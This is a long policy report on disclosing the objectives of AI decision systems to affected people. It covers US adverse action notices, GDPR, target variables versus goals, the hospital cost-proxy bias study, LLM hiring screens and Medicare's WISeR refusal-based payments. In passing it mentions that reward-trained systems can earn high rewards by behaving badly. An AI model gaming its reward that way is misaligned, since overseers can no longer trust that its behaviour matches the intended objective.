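# Disclosing a Deployed AI System's Objectives to the People It Makes Decisions About

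## Credit notices, data-protection notices and the question of objectives

When an AI system makes or helps make a decision about someone, disclosing its objectives means telling that person what its makers trained it to achieve and what the organisation using it wants from it. Lenders, employers, landlords, insurers and public agencies use such systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a flat, a medical payment or a benefit. In the United States and the European Union, the law often entitles people who get an unfavourable decision to an explanation, which usually covers the data or the reasons but seldom the objective.

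Suppose an online lender refuses a woman a loan of $10,000. The lender could tell her four things:

- that an AI system scored her application;
- which data the system used (her form, a credit report, six months of bank transactions);
- which factors counted against her, say a short time in her job and high card balances;
- what the system is for: its makers trained it to predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind within two years, and the lender uses the prediction to keep its losses down.

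Objectives are a different kind of information from the rest of that list. Someone with full access to the lender's software could inspect it to find out that it uses AI, which data it takes in, and how the score moves when a factor changes. But the model at its centre is only a formula that turns data into a score. It contains no record of why its makers chose to predict late payment, or of what the lender hopes to gain from the score.

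In a set of lecture slides, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst (2023) makes much the same distinction, separating what a system decided, how it decides, and why it decides that way. He puts the choice of what to predict under "why", and adds that answers to "why" must come from outside the model. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, had already argued that anyone who wants to know why the rules are what they are needs an account of how people developed the model, not just of the model itself.

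The applicant also cannot work out the objective from the factors in the notice. A short time in her job might count against her in a model that predicts missed payments, or in one that predicts how much profit a customer will bring, perhaps because people like her tend to repay early. Two lenders using these different models could send her the same letter, and both letters would be accurate, but she would have quite different grounds for complaint against each lender.

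A statement of objectives is the part of a notice that covers what the system's makers trained it to achieve and what the organisation uses it for. It is most useful when the real objective differs from what people assume. Most people assume that a lender wants its money back, so the objective for an ordinary loan may seem too obvious to state, and sometimes it is. But an applicant cannot tell whether the real objective differs from what she assumes until somebody tells her.

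### Who builds the system and who uses it

The developer is the organisation that builds or trains the system. The deployer uses the system to make decisions about people, and an affected person is someone those decisions are about. A large bank may be both developer and deployer, while a small lender more often buys a score from a specialist.

When the developer and deployer are separate organisations, the developer knows what it trained the model to predict but may not know what a given customer does with the predictions, and the deployer may never have seen how the model was trained, even though it knows its own business aims. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter in a European training course on AI and data protection, gives the example of a hospital that builds a chatbot on a language model bought from a supplier. The supplier is unlikely to disclose the model's configuration,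 yet the hospital remains responsible for the data processing it controls. If a duty to disclose objectives falls on the deployer alone, the deployer will likewise be responsible for information it may not have.

To train a credit model, a developer might gather 200,000 old loans with known outcomes and choose one outcome for the model to predict, such as whether the borrower fell 90 days behind on payments. That outcome is the target variable. A computer then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring its predictions for the old loans closer to what happened. The quantity this process increases or decreases, here the prediction error, is the training objective.

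The finished model is then applied to new applicants, and the lender needs a rule for turning its output into a decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the simplest one. The model takes an application *z* and predicts a probability of default, *f(z)*, and the lender refuses the application when *f(z)* is above a cut-off, τ. If an applicant's predicted risk is 11 per cent, a lender with a cut-off of 8 per cent will refuse her, while a lender with a cut-off of 12 per cent will lend to her.

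The cut-off is a decision rule, and training the model does not determine it. The lender sets it to suit its own goal, which might be fewer defaults this year or a larger market share. So an applicant who learned only what the model predicts would be missing part of the objective.

### The American credit notice

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant an adverse action notice listing the principal reasons for the refusal. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender that relied on a credit bureau's report had to tell the applicant so and give the bureau's name and address, but it did not have to give reasons for the refusal. Representative Leonor Sullivan said in 1975 that, as a result, many refused applicants went to the bureau and found nothing in their record that anyone could consider adverse. Her remarks are in the White House's *H.R. 6516*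 (1976), a file of papers on the bill that required lenders to give reasons.

The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1974) banned credit discrimination based on sex or marital status. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* extended the ban to race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds, and gave applicants who were refused credit the right to be told why. Sullivan's proposal for such a right failed in the House committee on an 18–18 tie, but the Senate added one.

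According to the Senate committee's report, the notice requirement was meant first to expose and deter discrimination, because lenders would give up discriminatory practices "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions". The committee also wanted applicants to be able to correct decisions based on wrong or incomplete information. It expected refused applicants to learn where their credit was weak, which it said would have a beneficial competitive effect on the credit market.

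The committee knew that lenders were already scoring applicants by formula. It described systems that gave points for eight to twelve characteristics, weighted by how earlier customers had behaved, and it printed one large retailer's results from the spring of 1974. Accounts two to eight months behind made up 10.23 per cent of all balances among customers who scored between 180 and 189, and 2.02 per cent among those who scored 330 or more. The senators could therefore see that such scores were meant to predict late payment.

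Yet the sample refusal letter in the same report is a checklist of factors: length of employment, lack of credit references, time in residence, too many other obligations. It has no line for what the points predict. The omission was probably deliberate. An applicant who wants to improve her standing needs to know which factor to work on, and few people in 1976 would have wondered what a department store wanted from a credit score.

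### The European data-protection notice

European law ties disclosure to the use of personal data rather than to a refusal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, requires an organisation to inform people when it obtains their data and again whenever they ask for access to it. For certain automated decisions, the organisation must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The aims are fairness, meaning that nobody should use a person's data in ways hidden from her, and contestability. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* ties "meaningful" to contestability: the information must let a person understand the processing and decide whether to use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. By that standard, source code would be useless to most people.

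The two legal models also differ in timing. An American applicant receives reasons after a refusal, while a European can learn something before any decision and can ask for more even after an approval. The GDPR also requires organisations to state the purposes for which they process personal data. This is closer to an objective than anything in the American notice, but a phrase like "assessing creditworthiness" doesn't specify what the model predicts or where the cut-off lies.

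A later American document, the White House's non-binding 2022 blueprint for automated systems, did mention goals explicitly. It called for notice that a system is in use and an explanation of how and why the system contributed to an outcome. It listed "the goal and use cases for the system" separately, among the contents of summary reports that organisations should make public whenever possible. Stating the goal in a public report helps people who study such systems, but the information may never reach the woman whose loan the lender refused.

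### What a statement of objectives could be for

Not all of the 1970s aims for credit notices apply to statements of objectives. An applicant can pay down a card or correct an entry in her credit report, but she cannot change what a developer trained a model to predict. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, distinguish explanations that justify a decision from explanations that guide a person towards a different one. They place principal reasons nearer to justification, since a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. A statement of objectives is almost entirely a justification. It tells applicants little about how to get credit, so a drafter who wants one will need another purpose for it.

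One possible purpose of disclosing a system's objective is to help people contest its decisions. The White House blueprint recounts the case of an older client with disabilities who lost home care funded by Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The client's lawyer could not find out why, and learned only from a witness at a court hearing that the state had adopted a new algorithm. Knowing that an algorithm exists helps, but knowing its objective can also give someone an argument against the decision. For example, a renter rejected because of a score trained to predict missed loan repayments could object that the score measures the wrong thing for rent. A statement of the objective has to arrive while the person can still appeal. It works if recipients bring challenges they could not otherwise have brought, and if more bad decisions are reversed as a result.

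A statement of objectives might also help people choose another provider. The Tow Center's *Transparency* treats better-informed choice, in buying as in voting, as the goal of any transparency policy. A notice sent after a refusal comes late for that purpose. The applicant needs a pre-use notice, given before the system is used on her, and rival lenders need to describe their objectives in terms she can compare. The sign of success would be people comparing providers and switching. This purpose doesn't apply where there is no other provider, as with a public benefit.

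O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, notes that transparency can support a broader discussion of when and how organisations should use algorithms at all. Journalists, regulators and researchers would be the main readers of disclosures meant for this kind of public scrutiny, and refused applicants would not need to read them. For the scrutiny to work, outsiders must be able to collect the statements, compare them and debate whether a given objective is acceptable.

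The last purpose of notice is to restrain the deployer, which it can do even if hardly anyone reads it. O'Shaughnessy cites an officer of one creditor who said that notice duties force model builders to ask themselves, "[a]re you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?" The officer was speaking of variables, but the question applies at least as well to objectives. Other analysts whom O'Shaughnessy cites think credit notices have little practical value for consumers because so few are actionable. Both views can be right, because a notice that teaches nobody anything may still have changed what the lender was willing to build. Evidence of this would have to come from deployers' conduct, such as targets they dropped or cut-offs they moved before they had to publish. It is hard to get because nobody sees the system that a lender decided against. Restraint also depends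 on the statement being true. Shanklin and colleagues point out, about reasons rather than objectives, that a creditor free to misdescribe its decision could give an innocuous reason while still acting on the real one.

A single notice can pass one of these tests and fail another. Shanklin and colleagues give an example using a method that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for selecting principal reasons. Four factors raise an applicant's predicted risk, measured on a logarithmic scale. Past missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4, but either one alone adds nothing. The method assigns 2 to each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. The notice correctly identifies the factors with the largest shares of the risk. But if the entry for credit use was a mistake, correcting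 it would cut the risk by 4, more than correcting either listed factor, and the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Anyone drafting a rule that requires a statement of objectives faces a similar choice between writing for applicants and writing for researchers. Two sentences that a refused applicant can use in an appeal will usually give too little detail to a researcher comparing forty lenders, but most applicants will not finish reading a document detailed enough for the researcher.

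## Choosing which objectives to disclose

A law that required lenders to disclose "the objective" of an AI system would leave them free to choose among at least four true answers. The lender that refused the $10,000 loan could give any of these:

- its deployer goal, meaning what it wants from using the system: lower losses on small loans;
- the target variable: falling 90 days behind within two years;
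- the training objective: the smallest possible average error in predicting that outcome;
- the decision rule: refuse anyone whose predicted risk is above 8 per cent.

A lender that wanted to disclose as little as possible would pick a vague goal ("responsible lending") or a technical training objective ("we minimise squared error"). Either answer would be true but unhelpful to the applicant. The drafters of a disclosure requirement therefore have to specify which layers of objectives it covers.

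### What the training formula leaves open

When a developer trains a model on past cases, a computer searches for the formula *f* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

(1/*n*) × Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of past cases, say 200,000 loans, and *i* numbers them from 1 to *n*. For borrower *i*, *xᵢ* is what the lender knew when she applied, and *yᵢ* is 1 if she later fell 90 days behind and 0 if she did not. The model's prediction for her is *f*(*xᵢ*). The loss, *L*, measures how far the prediction was from the outcome, Σ adds up the losses for all the borrowers, and dividing by *n* gives the average.

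Suppose *L* is the square of the gap, and the model gave a borrower an 11 per cent risk. If she kept up her payments, the loss is 0.11 squared, or about 0.01. If she fell behind, it is 0.89 squared, or about 0.79. The computer keeps adjusting *f* until the average loss stops falling.

People choose *x*, *y* and *L*, and the computer finds only *f*. Data cannot determine which *y* is right. Suppose a borrower took out $10,000 for three years at 10 per cent interest and repaid it all after four months. She was an ideal customer if *y* records late payment, but a poor one if *y* records profit, because she paid about $320 in interest instead of about $1,600. A model trained on the first *y* will favour applicants who resemble her, and a model trained on the second will score them lower. Both models can be equally accurate. The lender has to make a policy decision about whether to look for people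 who repay or people who are profitable.

The choice of *L* can matter too. A lender might count a missed default as five times as bad as a false alarm, which would raise predicted risks for everyone. Most choices of *L*, though, make little practical difference.

A prediction also has no effect until somebody acts on it. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that the same traffic model will suggest different routes depending on whether the operator wants drivers to arrive sooner or burn less fuel.

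### When cost stood in for illness

The best-known example of a badly chosen *y* comes from American hospitals. Many health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex medical needs, and they use commercial software to find those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied one widely used product. The health systems wanted to find the sickest patients, but the software's target variable was how much each patient's care would cost.

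The researchers compared the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one academic hospital with direct signs of illness, such as the number of chronic conditions. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients.

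The software had predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and a model trained on spending scored them as healthier. If the hospital had instead admitted patients so that Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick, the share of Black patients among those getting extra help would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

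People often mistake that figure for the effect of changing the target, which the researchers tested separately. They trained three models on the same data to predict total cost, avoidable cost and the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up about 14 per cent of the highest-risk group under the first model, 21 per cent under the second and 27 per cent under the third, so changing only the target nearly doubled their share. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut their measure of the bias by 84 per cent.

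It is less certain how far the result extends to other products. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* repeats the researchers' warning that they had studied a single algorithm at a single medical centre. But later work suggests that the general problem is harder to detect than it first appeared. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have passed the model, since cost is easy to measure and the model predicted it reliably. More data may not help either. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the hospital case to examine how the choice of input variables matters when the target is only a proxy for what people care about. There is some progress on detection. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that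 picked out the least biased of the same three targets from a sample of 1,024 patients.

A statement of objectives could have exposed this problem in one sentence: "This score predicts what your care will cost." A doctor who read it might have asked about a patient who was very ill but had rarely been able to get treatment. A statement that gave only the deployer goal, such as "this score helps us find patients with complex needs", would have described the hospital's intentions honestly but hidden the fault. Readers need to know both the goal and the target to see the fault, because it is the difference between them.

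### A language model that screens applicants

Suppose an employer uses a general-purpose language model to sort 300 applications for a warehouse supervisor's job. The developer trained the model in stages, none of which was designed for this job.

In the first stage, the model learned to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. The computer reduced

−(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*wₜ* | *w₁*, …, *wₜ₋₁*)

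where *T* is the number of words, *wₜ* is the word at position *t*, and *p* is the probability that the model gave to that word after reading the words before it. (Real systems use fragments of words.) If the model gave the actual next word a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave it one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. This has the same form as the loan formula, with the next word as *y*.

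In the second stage, people pick the better of two answers, or another AI model does so by following written principles. The developer typically trains a separate model to predict these ratings and uses its scores as a reward. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Gilbert and colleagues write the general aim of such training as maximizing Σ *γᵗrₜ*, where *rₜ* is the reward at step *t* and *γ*, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. They describe language models as serving "a variety of engineered objectives", including predicting the next word, safety and helpfulness. An applicant told only that the model "was trained to be helpful" would not know whom it was trained to help.

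Some developers answer part of that question in a behaviour specification, a written statement of how they intend the model to behave. OpenAI revised its *Model Spec* several times during 2025, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Broadly, both companies give most weight to their own rules, then to instructions from the business that builds a product on the model, then to those from the person using the product. (OpenAI calls that business the "developer", but this report calls it the deployer.) The job applicant has no place in this order. Both companies intend their models to treat any instructions inside a document, such as her CV, as information rather than as orders. Anthropic does list things that a business may not make Claude do to users, including illegal discrimination, but the user of a hiring tool is the recruiter, not the applicant.

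These specifications are still a useful form of disclosure. Anyone can read them, and they are dated, so a regulator can find out which version applied when an employer made its decision. But they cover every use of a model, so an applicant would learn nothing from them about the criteria for a particular job. They also record what the developer intended, which may differ from what the model learned.

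The employer's own instructions matter far more to the applicant. Say the recruiter tells the model to rank the 300 applications and to prefer people with steady employment. That instruction serves as a target variable and as part of the decision rule, although nobody trained the model on it or compared its rankings with how earlier hires turned out. The employer could truthfully write, "We used a general-purpose language model to rank applications and told it to prefer steady employment." A woman who had spent three years caring for a parent would then know to object to the preference for steady employment. It would be false for the employer to write that its system "was trained to identify good supervisors".

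For each layer, the table shows who knows it, whether one sentence can describe it truthfully, and what an affected person could do with the information.

| Layer | Who knows it | Does it fit in one true sentence? | What a person could contest with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer goal | Deployer | Yes, but it is easy to make vague | Whether the goal is acceptable, and whether the target serves it |
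| Target variable | Developer, and the deployer if it asks | Yes | Whether the predicted outcome fits the decision |
| Training objective of a predictive model | Developer | Yes, for a specialist | Very little, unless some errors count more than others |
| Decision rule | Deployer | Yes for a single cut-off; harder where staff can override it | Whether the deployer applied its own rule to her |
| Next-word training | Developer, and anyone who follows the field | Yes | Nothing about her case |
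| Reward from ratings | Developer | Only roughly | Very little |
| Behaviour specification | Everyone, where the developer publishes it | No, but a name and date can point to it | Whether the deployer broke the developer's rules |
| Deployer's instructions to a language model | Deployer | Usually, if they are short | Whether the criteria are lawful and relevant |

Based on this comparison, a notice about a predictive model should state the deployer's goal, the target variable and the decision rule. If a language model did the screening, the notice should give the deployer's instructions instead of the target variable. The other layers are more useful to regulators and researchers, who can read them in a public file.

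### Medicare's WISeR programme

Deployers rarely publish their goals in any detail. An exception is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, a trial in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. It began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and should run until the end of 2031. For more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators, doctors in those states must either request approval first or have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays. In each state, a private technology company reviews the requests and claims with the help of AI.

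CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, said in *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) that its goal was to make sure the chosen services follow "clinical and evidence-based guidelines". Any insurer might print that goal on a notice. CMS was acting under a law that lets it test ways to reduce spending while preserving or improving the quality of care.

The payment rules are more revealing. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a company earns money when it turns a request down. For each refusal that qualifies, CMS pays

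*B* × (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × *q*

where *B* is the average amount that Medicare spends locally when a patient has the procedure. The discount, *d*, is the share of claims for the procedure that Medicare's existing contractors already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that the company earns nothing for savings that predate it. The last term, *q*, depends on the company's quality score and can be 1, 0.95 or 0.90. If *B* is $2,000 and *d* is 10 per cent, one refusal brings in $450 at the highest quality score and $405 at the lowest. An approval brings in nothing.

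CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. A company can collect payment only once per patient for a given procedure, and it loses the payment if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold money or remove a company from the trial. These measures make careless refusals less profitable, but the companies still earn nothing by approving requests. Medicare's ordinary contractors have no such interest in the result. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision from Congress's audit office, explains that CMS pays them according to what their reviews cost.

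The formula shows that a deployer's goal can be specific enough to be worth disclosing. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, from the health-policy research organisation KFF, states in one clause that the companies can receive a share of the savings from services that are denied. None of this is evidence that any company trained a model to refuse requests, because the formula describes what the companies gain from refusals, not what their models predict.

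A patient could make only limited use of that clause. Her appeal depends on whether the treatment meets Medicare's coverage criteria, which don't include the company's pay. The clause would still give her a good reason to ask her doctor to resubmit the request. If the resubmission succeeds, the company loses its payment.

The payment arrangement has had more effect on public debate, although complaints about delays have also played a large part. In May 2026, GAO decided that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* describes how this made a repeal vote possible. CMS had by then postponed two of the procedures. In July, the Senate defeated the repeal along party lines. Olsen's *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026) reports that some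 lawmakers had argued that the programme was delaying care for older people.

In October the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had sued for the programme's records, released more than 800 new pages. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) use them to argue for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government. In one letter, from March 2026, CMS told the Washington contractor that it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions". Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, notes that the letters do not show that anyone lost necessary care. A House committee had approved a bill to defund the programme, but the bill stalled, and a temporary spending law keeps WISeR running until at least 11 December 2026.

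### Proposals for publishing objectives

Legal scholars, philosophers and computer scientists have each proposed that organisations publish their systems' objectives, but for different readers. Writing about American government agencies, Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see what information officials hold and what they do, from "reasoned transparency", which requires officials to explain why they acted. An agency that releases all its source code has provided fishbowl transparency but may not have explained its actions.

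Coglianese and Lehr then ask what an agency that relies on machine learning would have to disclose under existing law. The US Constitution requires the government to have a rational basis for taking away someone's liberty or property. Coglianese and Lehr argue that the agency could meet this test by disclosing the outcome variable and the objective function, which correspond to the target variable and the training objective. To satisfy the right to a fair procedure, the agency should also give the person the data it holds about her, the system's error rate on test cases, and evidence that the software ran correctly. If someone challenges the system in court as arbitrary, the agency must justify its choice of outcome variable and explain the trade-offs it made. If it adopted the system through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites public comment,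 it must also respond to meaningful comments.

The last requirement is the most valuable because the rational-basis test is very weak. Coglianese and Lehr themselves call it "hardly any test at all". A public hospital would probably pass if it disclosed that its system predicted cost and minimised the error of its predictions. It would not have to explain why it used cost to find the sick unless somebody could demand a justification. These rules do not apply to private lenders or employers.

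Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò make a broader proposal in *Transparency as Design Publicity* (2021). They treat an algorithm as something designed for a purpose, and ask its designers to publish the goal, how they made it measurable, and evidence of how well the system achieves it. This covers the step from "need" to "cost" that went wrong in the hospitals. They also draw on John Rawls's idea that a fair procedure can make its results fair. They argue that if the goal is justifiable, and the organisation pursues it consistently and well enough, every resulting decision is justified, even one based on a wrong prediction. This argument is harder to accept, because most people wouldn't think a mistaken refusal justified just because the lender makes few mistakes, particularly if the applicant had no chance to correct it.

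Gilbert and colleagues focus mainly on objectives that change. They propose that developers keep a Reward Report, a document with six sections: system details, optimisation intent, institutional interface, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. In the section on intent, the designers explain the system's numerical objective in ordinary language, so that people can check whether it "matches with the effects they observe or experience". They also list the measures they used to tune the system but left out of the reward, and any known cases of similar systems earning high rewards by behaving badly. Another section covers how people can contest decisions.

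*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) had presented reward reports as documentation to write before deployment. Gilbert and colleagues want developers to keep revising them and to log what changed and why. When they tried the format on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, it raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model and who could veto its operation. Loan applicants are unlikely to read such a report, but a short refusal notice could cite the version that applied. If a lender changed its target from late payment to profit in June, the log would show which target it had used for a refusal in May.

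### Reasons for one's own case

The main objection to all these proposals is that a refused applicant wants to know why the lender refused *her*. The objective is the same for every applicant, so it cannot explain why she failed and her neighbour succeeded.

A lawsuit that Coglianese and Lehr discuss lends this some support. A Houston school district used a private company's software to rate its teachers and dismissed some who rated poorly. The teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal court rejected their claim that the system had no rational basis. But it let their claim about unfair procedure go forward, because they could not see the equations and data they needed to check their scores.

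Selbst and Barocas's reply depends on distinguishing inscrutable models from non-intuitive ones. A model is inscrutable if nobody can follow its rules, and non-intuitive if people can follow the rules but can't see how the factors relate to the outcome. Individual reasons help with inscrutability. If a lender tells an applicant that her choice of web browser counted against her, she will understand the statement but still won't know whether her browser is a sensible ground for refusing a loan. To judge that, she needs to know what the lender was trying to predict and why it thought the browser was relevant. Coglianese and Lehr disagree that this should matter legally. They think an agency can justify a decision without showing that its factors make intuitive sense, as long as the system is accurate and serves a valid purpose. Even on that view, people have to know what that purpose is.

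In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their own interests to the institutions that make decisions about them. To do this, they need to know both the rules and what is supposed to justify them. Someone who knows only how the rules were applied to her can argue that the institution made a mistake. If she also knows what the rules are for, she can argue that they are bad, or that they are good but don't suit her case.

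Organisations also set their goals well before any applicant appears. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*, compares designing decision criteria to writing regulations, and argues that explanation matters as much at that stage as when somebody applies the criteria to a case. A lender may have chosen its target variable years before it refuses an applicant, and a letter that explains only her own case gives her no way to question that choice.

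The objection is therefore right that a statement of objectives cannot replace individual reasons. If the lender has recorded a missed payment that never happened, the applicant needs to know about that record, and knowing the target variable will not help her. But individual reasons alone could have misled the hospital patients, even if their records were correct. A hospital could have truthfully told a patient that her score was low because her care had cost little the previous year. She might have taken this as a sign of good health unless the hospital had also told her that the score predicted spending.

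## Using US credit-notice law and the state laws modelled on it

American lenders already have to give each refused applicant individual reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act's phrase "specific reasons" almost certainly does not cover what a lender's model predicts. If it did, nobody would need a new law to obtain a statement of objectives. The regulations under the Act do come closer to covering the model's prediction target than any refusal letter would suggest.

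Congress put the notice duty in one short subsection. Most of the detail is in Regulation B and its official commentary, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Act. A lender that follows the commentary in good faith has a defence if sued, so lenders treat it much like law.

### When a lender must send a notice

The duty arises when a lender takes adverse action, which means refusing or revoking credit, worsening the terms of an existing account, or refusing to lend in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms the applicant requested. There is an exception for counter-offers that the applicant accepts. Suppose the woman who wanted $10,000 asked for it at 12 per cent interest and the lender offered it at 24. She is entitled to reasons if she turns the offer down, but not if she accepts it, because Regulation B then no longer counts the decision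 as adverse.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act may then entitle her to a different document, a risk-based pricing notice, if the lender used her credit report to give her materially worse terms than many of its other customers get. That notice includes her credit score and the main factors that lowered it, but not the lender's own reasons. The law therefore requires a fuller explanation of refusals than of prices, even though lenders' objectives probably vary more in pricing. A lender setting a rate may want to predict how much interest a borrower will accept as well as whether she will repay.

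The lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. It can include the reasons in the notice or tell her that she may ask for them. In the second case, she has 60 days to ask and the lender has another 30 to answer, so the reasons may arrive about four months after she applied.

### How many reasons, and how specific

Regulation B requires the lender to state the specific, principal reasons. A lender cannot just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a federal appeals court found that "credit references are insufficient" did not meet the requirement either.

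Lenders don't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help. If the lender used a score to decide the application, the reasons must come from the factors in the scoring system, and the lender may choose among several methods of picking them. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant got 15 points for time in her job and 20 for her card balances, and the people who just passed averaged 40 and 30. She is 25 points short on the first factor and 10 short on the second, so time in her job comes first. Another permitted method uses the average of all applicants. If those averages were 22 and 38, she would be 7 points short on time in her job and 18 short on her balances, so the order would reverse.

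If a lender automatically refuses an applicant because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, it must disclose that fact. This is the closest the regulation comes to requiring lenders to disclose a decision rule. If an applicant is refused because their predicted risk is 11 per cent and the cut-off is 8 per cent, the lender does not have to disclose either number.

### What the credit-report notice adds

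The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers more kinds of decision but requires less explanation. Anyone who takes adverse action over credit, insurance, a job or a flat based even partly on a consumer report must send a notice. A consumer report is information about someone's credit, character or way of life that a consumer reporting agency, such as a credit bureau, supplies for use in such decisions. The notice must name the agency, state that the agency did not make the decision, and explain the rights to a free copy of the report and to dispute errors in it. The Act sets no fixed deadline for the notice and doesn't require it to give a reason.

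If the decision-maker used a credit score, the notice must also include the score, its date, its supplier, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the score, in order of importance. If recent credit inquiries also lowered it but were not among those four, the notice must list them as a fifth factor. These factors explain the score, not the refusal, and under the commentary to Regulation B, listing them does not satisfy a lender's duty to give reasons.

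The Act defines a credit score partly as a prediction of "the likelihood of certain credit behaviors, including default", but it does not require anyone to tell the applicant which behavior a score predicts. A FICO score, the kind American lenders use most, estimates the chance that a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind within two years. An applicant who receives a score of 640 on a scale from 300 to 850 does not learn that outcome or the period. A score that predicted profit might fall outside the definition, in which case the lender would not have to disclose even the number.

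Mortgage applicants get slightly more information, because a 2003 amendment requires lenders to give them a standard text explaining that credit scores help the lender decide whether to make a loan and may affect the interest rate. This is a precedent for telling borrowers what a score is for. But because the wording is the same in every letter, it would not reveal that one lender had an unusual goal.

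### Could "specific reasons" include an objective?

If a lender refuses a woman because it expects her to repay early and bring in too little profit, then in ordinary English low expected profit is a reason for the refusal, and arguably the main one. A letter that mentioned only her short time in her job would omit that reason. The commentary forbids a lender to leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

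But the commentary uses "factors" to mean characteristics that the lender considered or scored, such as income or length of residence. Expected profit is what the system calculates from those characteristics, and Regulation B already treats a failing score as too vague to count as a reason. Two other comments present even stronger objections. Under one, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the other, it must disclose a factor like "age of automobile" even when the connection with creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant, but it need only name the factor.

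One definition in Regulation B deals with objectives. A lender may score applicants on their age only if its scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". To qualify, the system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, and it must have been developed to evaluate creditworthiness with respect to the lender's legitimate business interests, which include minimising bad-debt losses and operating expenses. A lender that relies on this definition must be able to show a regulator the system's target and its business goal, but it does not have to disclose either to applicants.

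An amendment could therefore use information that many lenders already have. Regulation B lists what a refusal notice must contain, and a new item might read:

> For each model that affected the decision, the notice should state what outcome the model predicts and over what period, what the creditor uses that prediction to achieve, and any cut-off that decided the application.

This should be listed separately from the principal reasons. Otherwise a lender trying to keep to four reasons might drop an individual one to make room, and the applicant needs both. The comment that excuses lenders from explaining how or why a factor mattered would need an exception. A lender that buys its score would also need a right to learn the target variable from the developer, much as lenders already depend on their score suppliers for the key factors.

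The CFPB could try to make this change itself, because the Act lets it write regulations to carry out the Act's purposes. A lender might argue that a duty to give reasons does not extend to objectives. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so an amendment by Congress would be safer.

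### Federal changes since 2025

In three circulars, the CFPB had interpreted the existing duties strictly. Circular 2022-03 warned lenders that a complicated algorithm was no excuse for vague or missing reasons. Circular 2023-03 explained that a lender using the checklist in Regulation B's sample letter should not tick the nearest item if the true reason was more specific. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped should describe the kind of spending and not just write "purchasing history". Circular 2024-06 applied the Fair Credit Reporting Act to background dossiers and algorithmic scores that employers buy from other companies.

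CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists all three circulars among dozens of documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. Applicants can no longer cite them as the agency's current view, but the withdrawal did not change the statutes, Regulation B or the commentary. A lender that answered "our algorithm is too complex to explain" would still violate the regulation. The appendix containing the sample letters still warns lenders against ticking the closest item when it was not the factor they used. None of the circulars required lenders to disclose an objective, so their withdrawal makes little difference to applicants seeking one.

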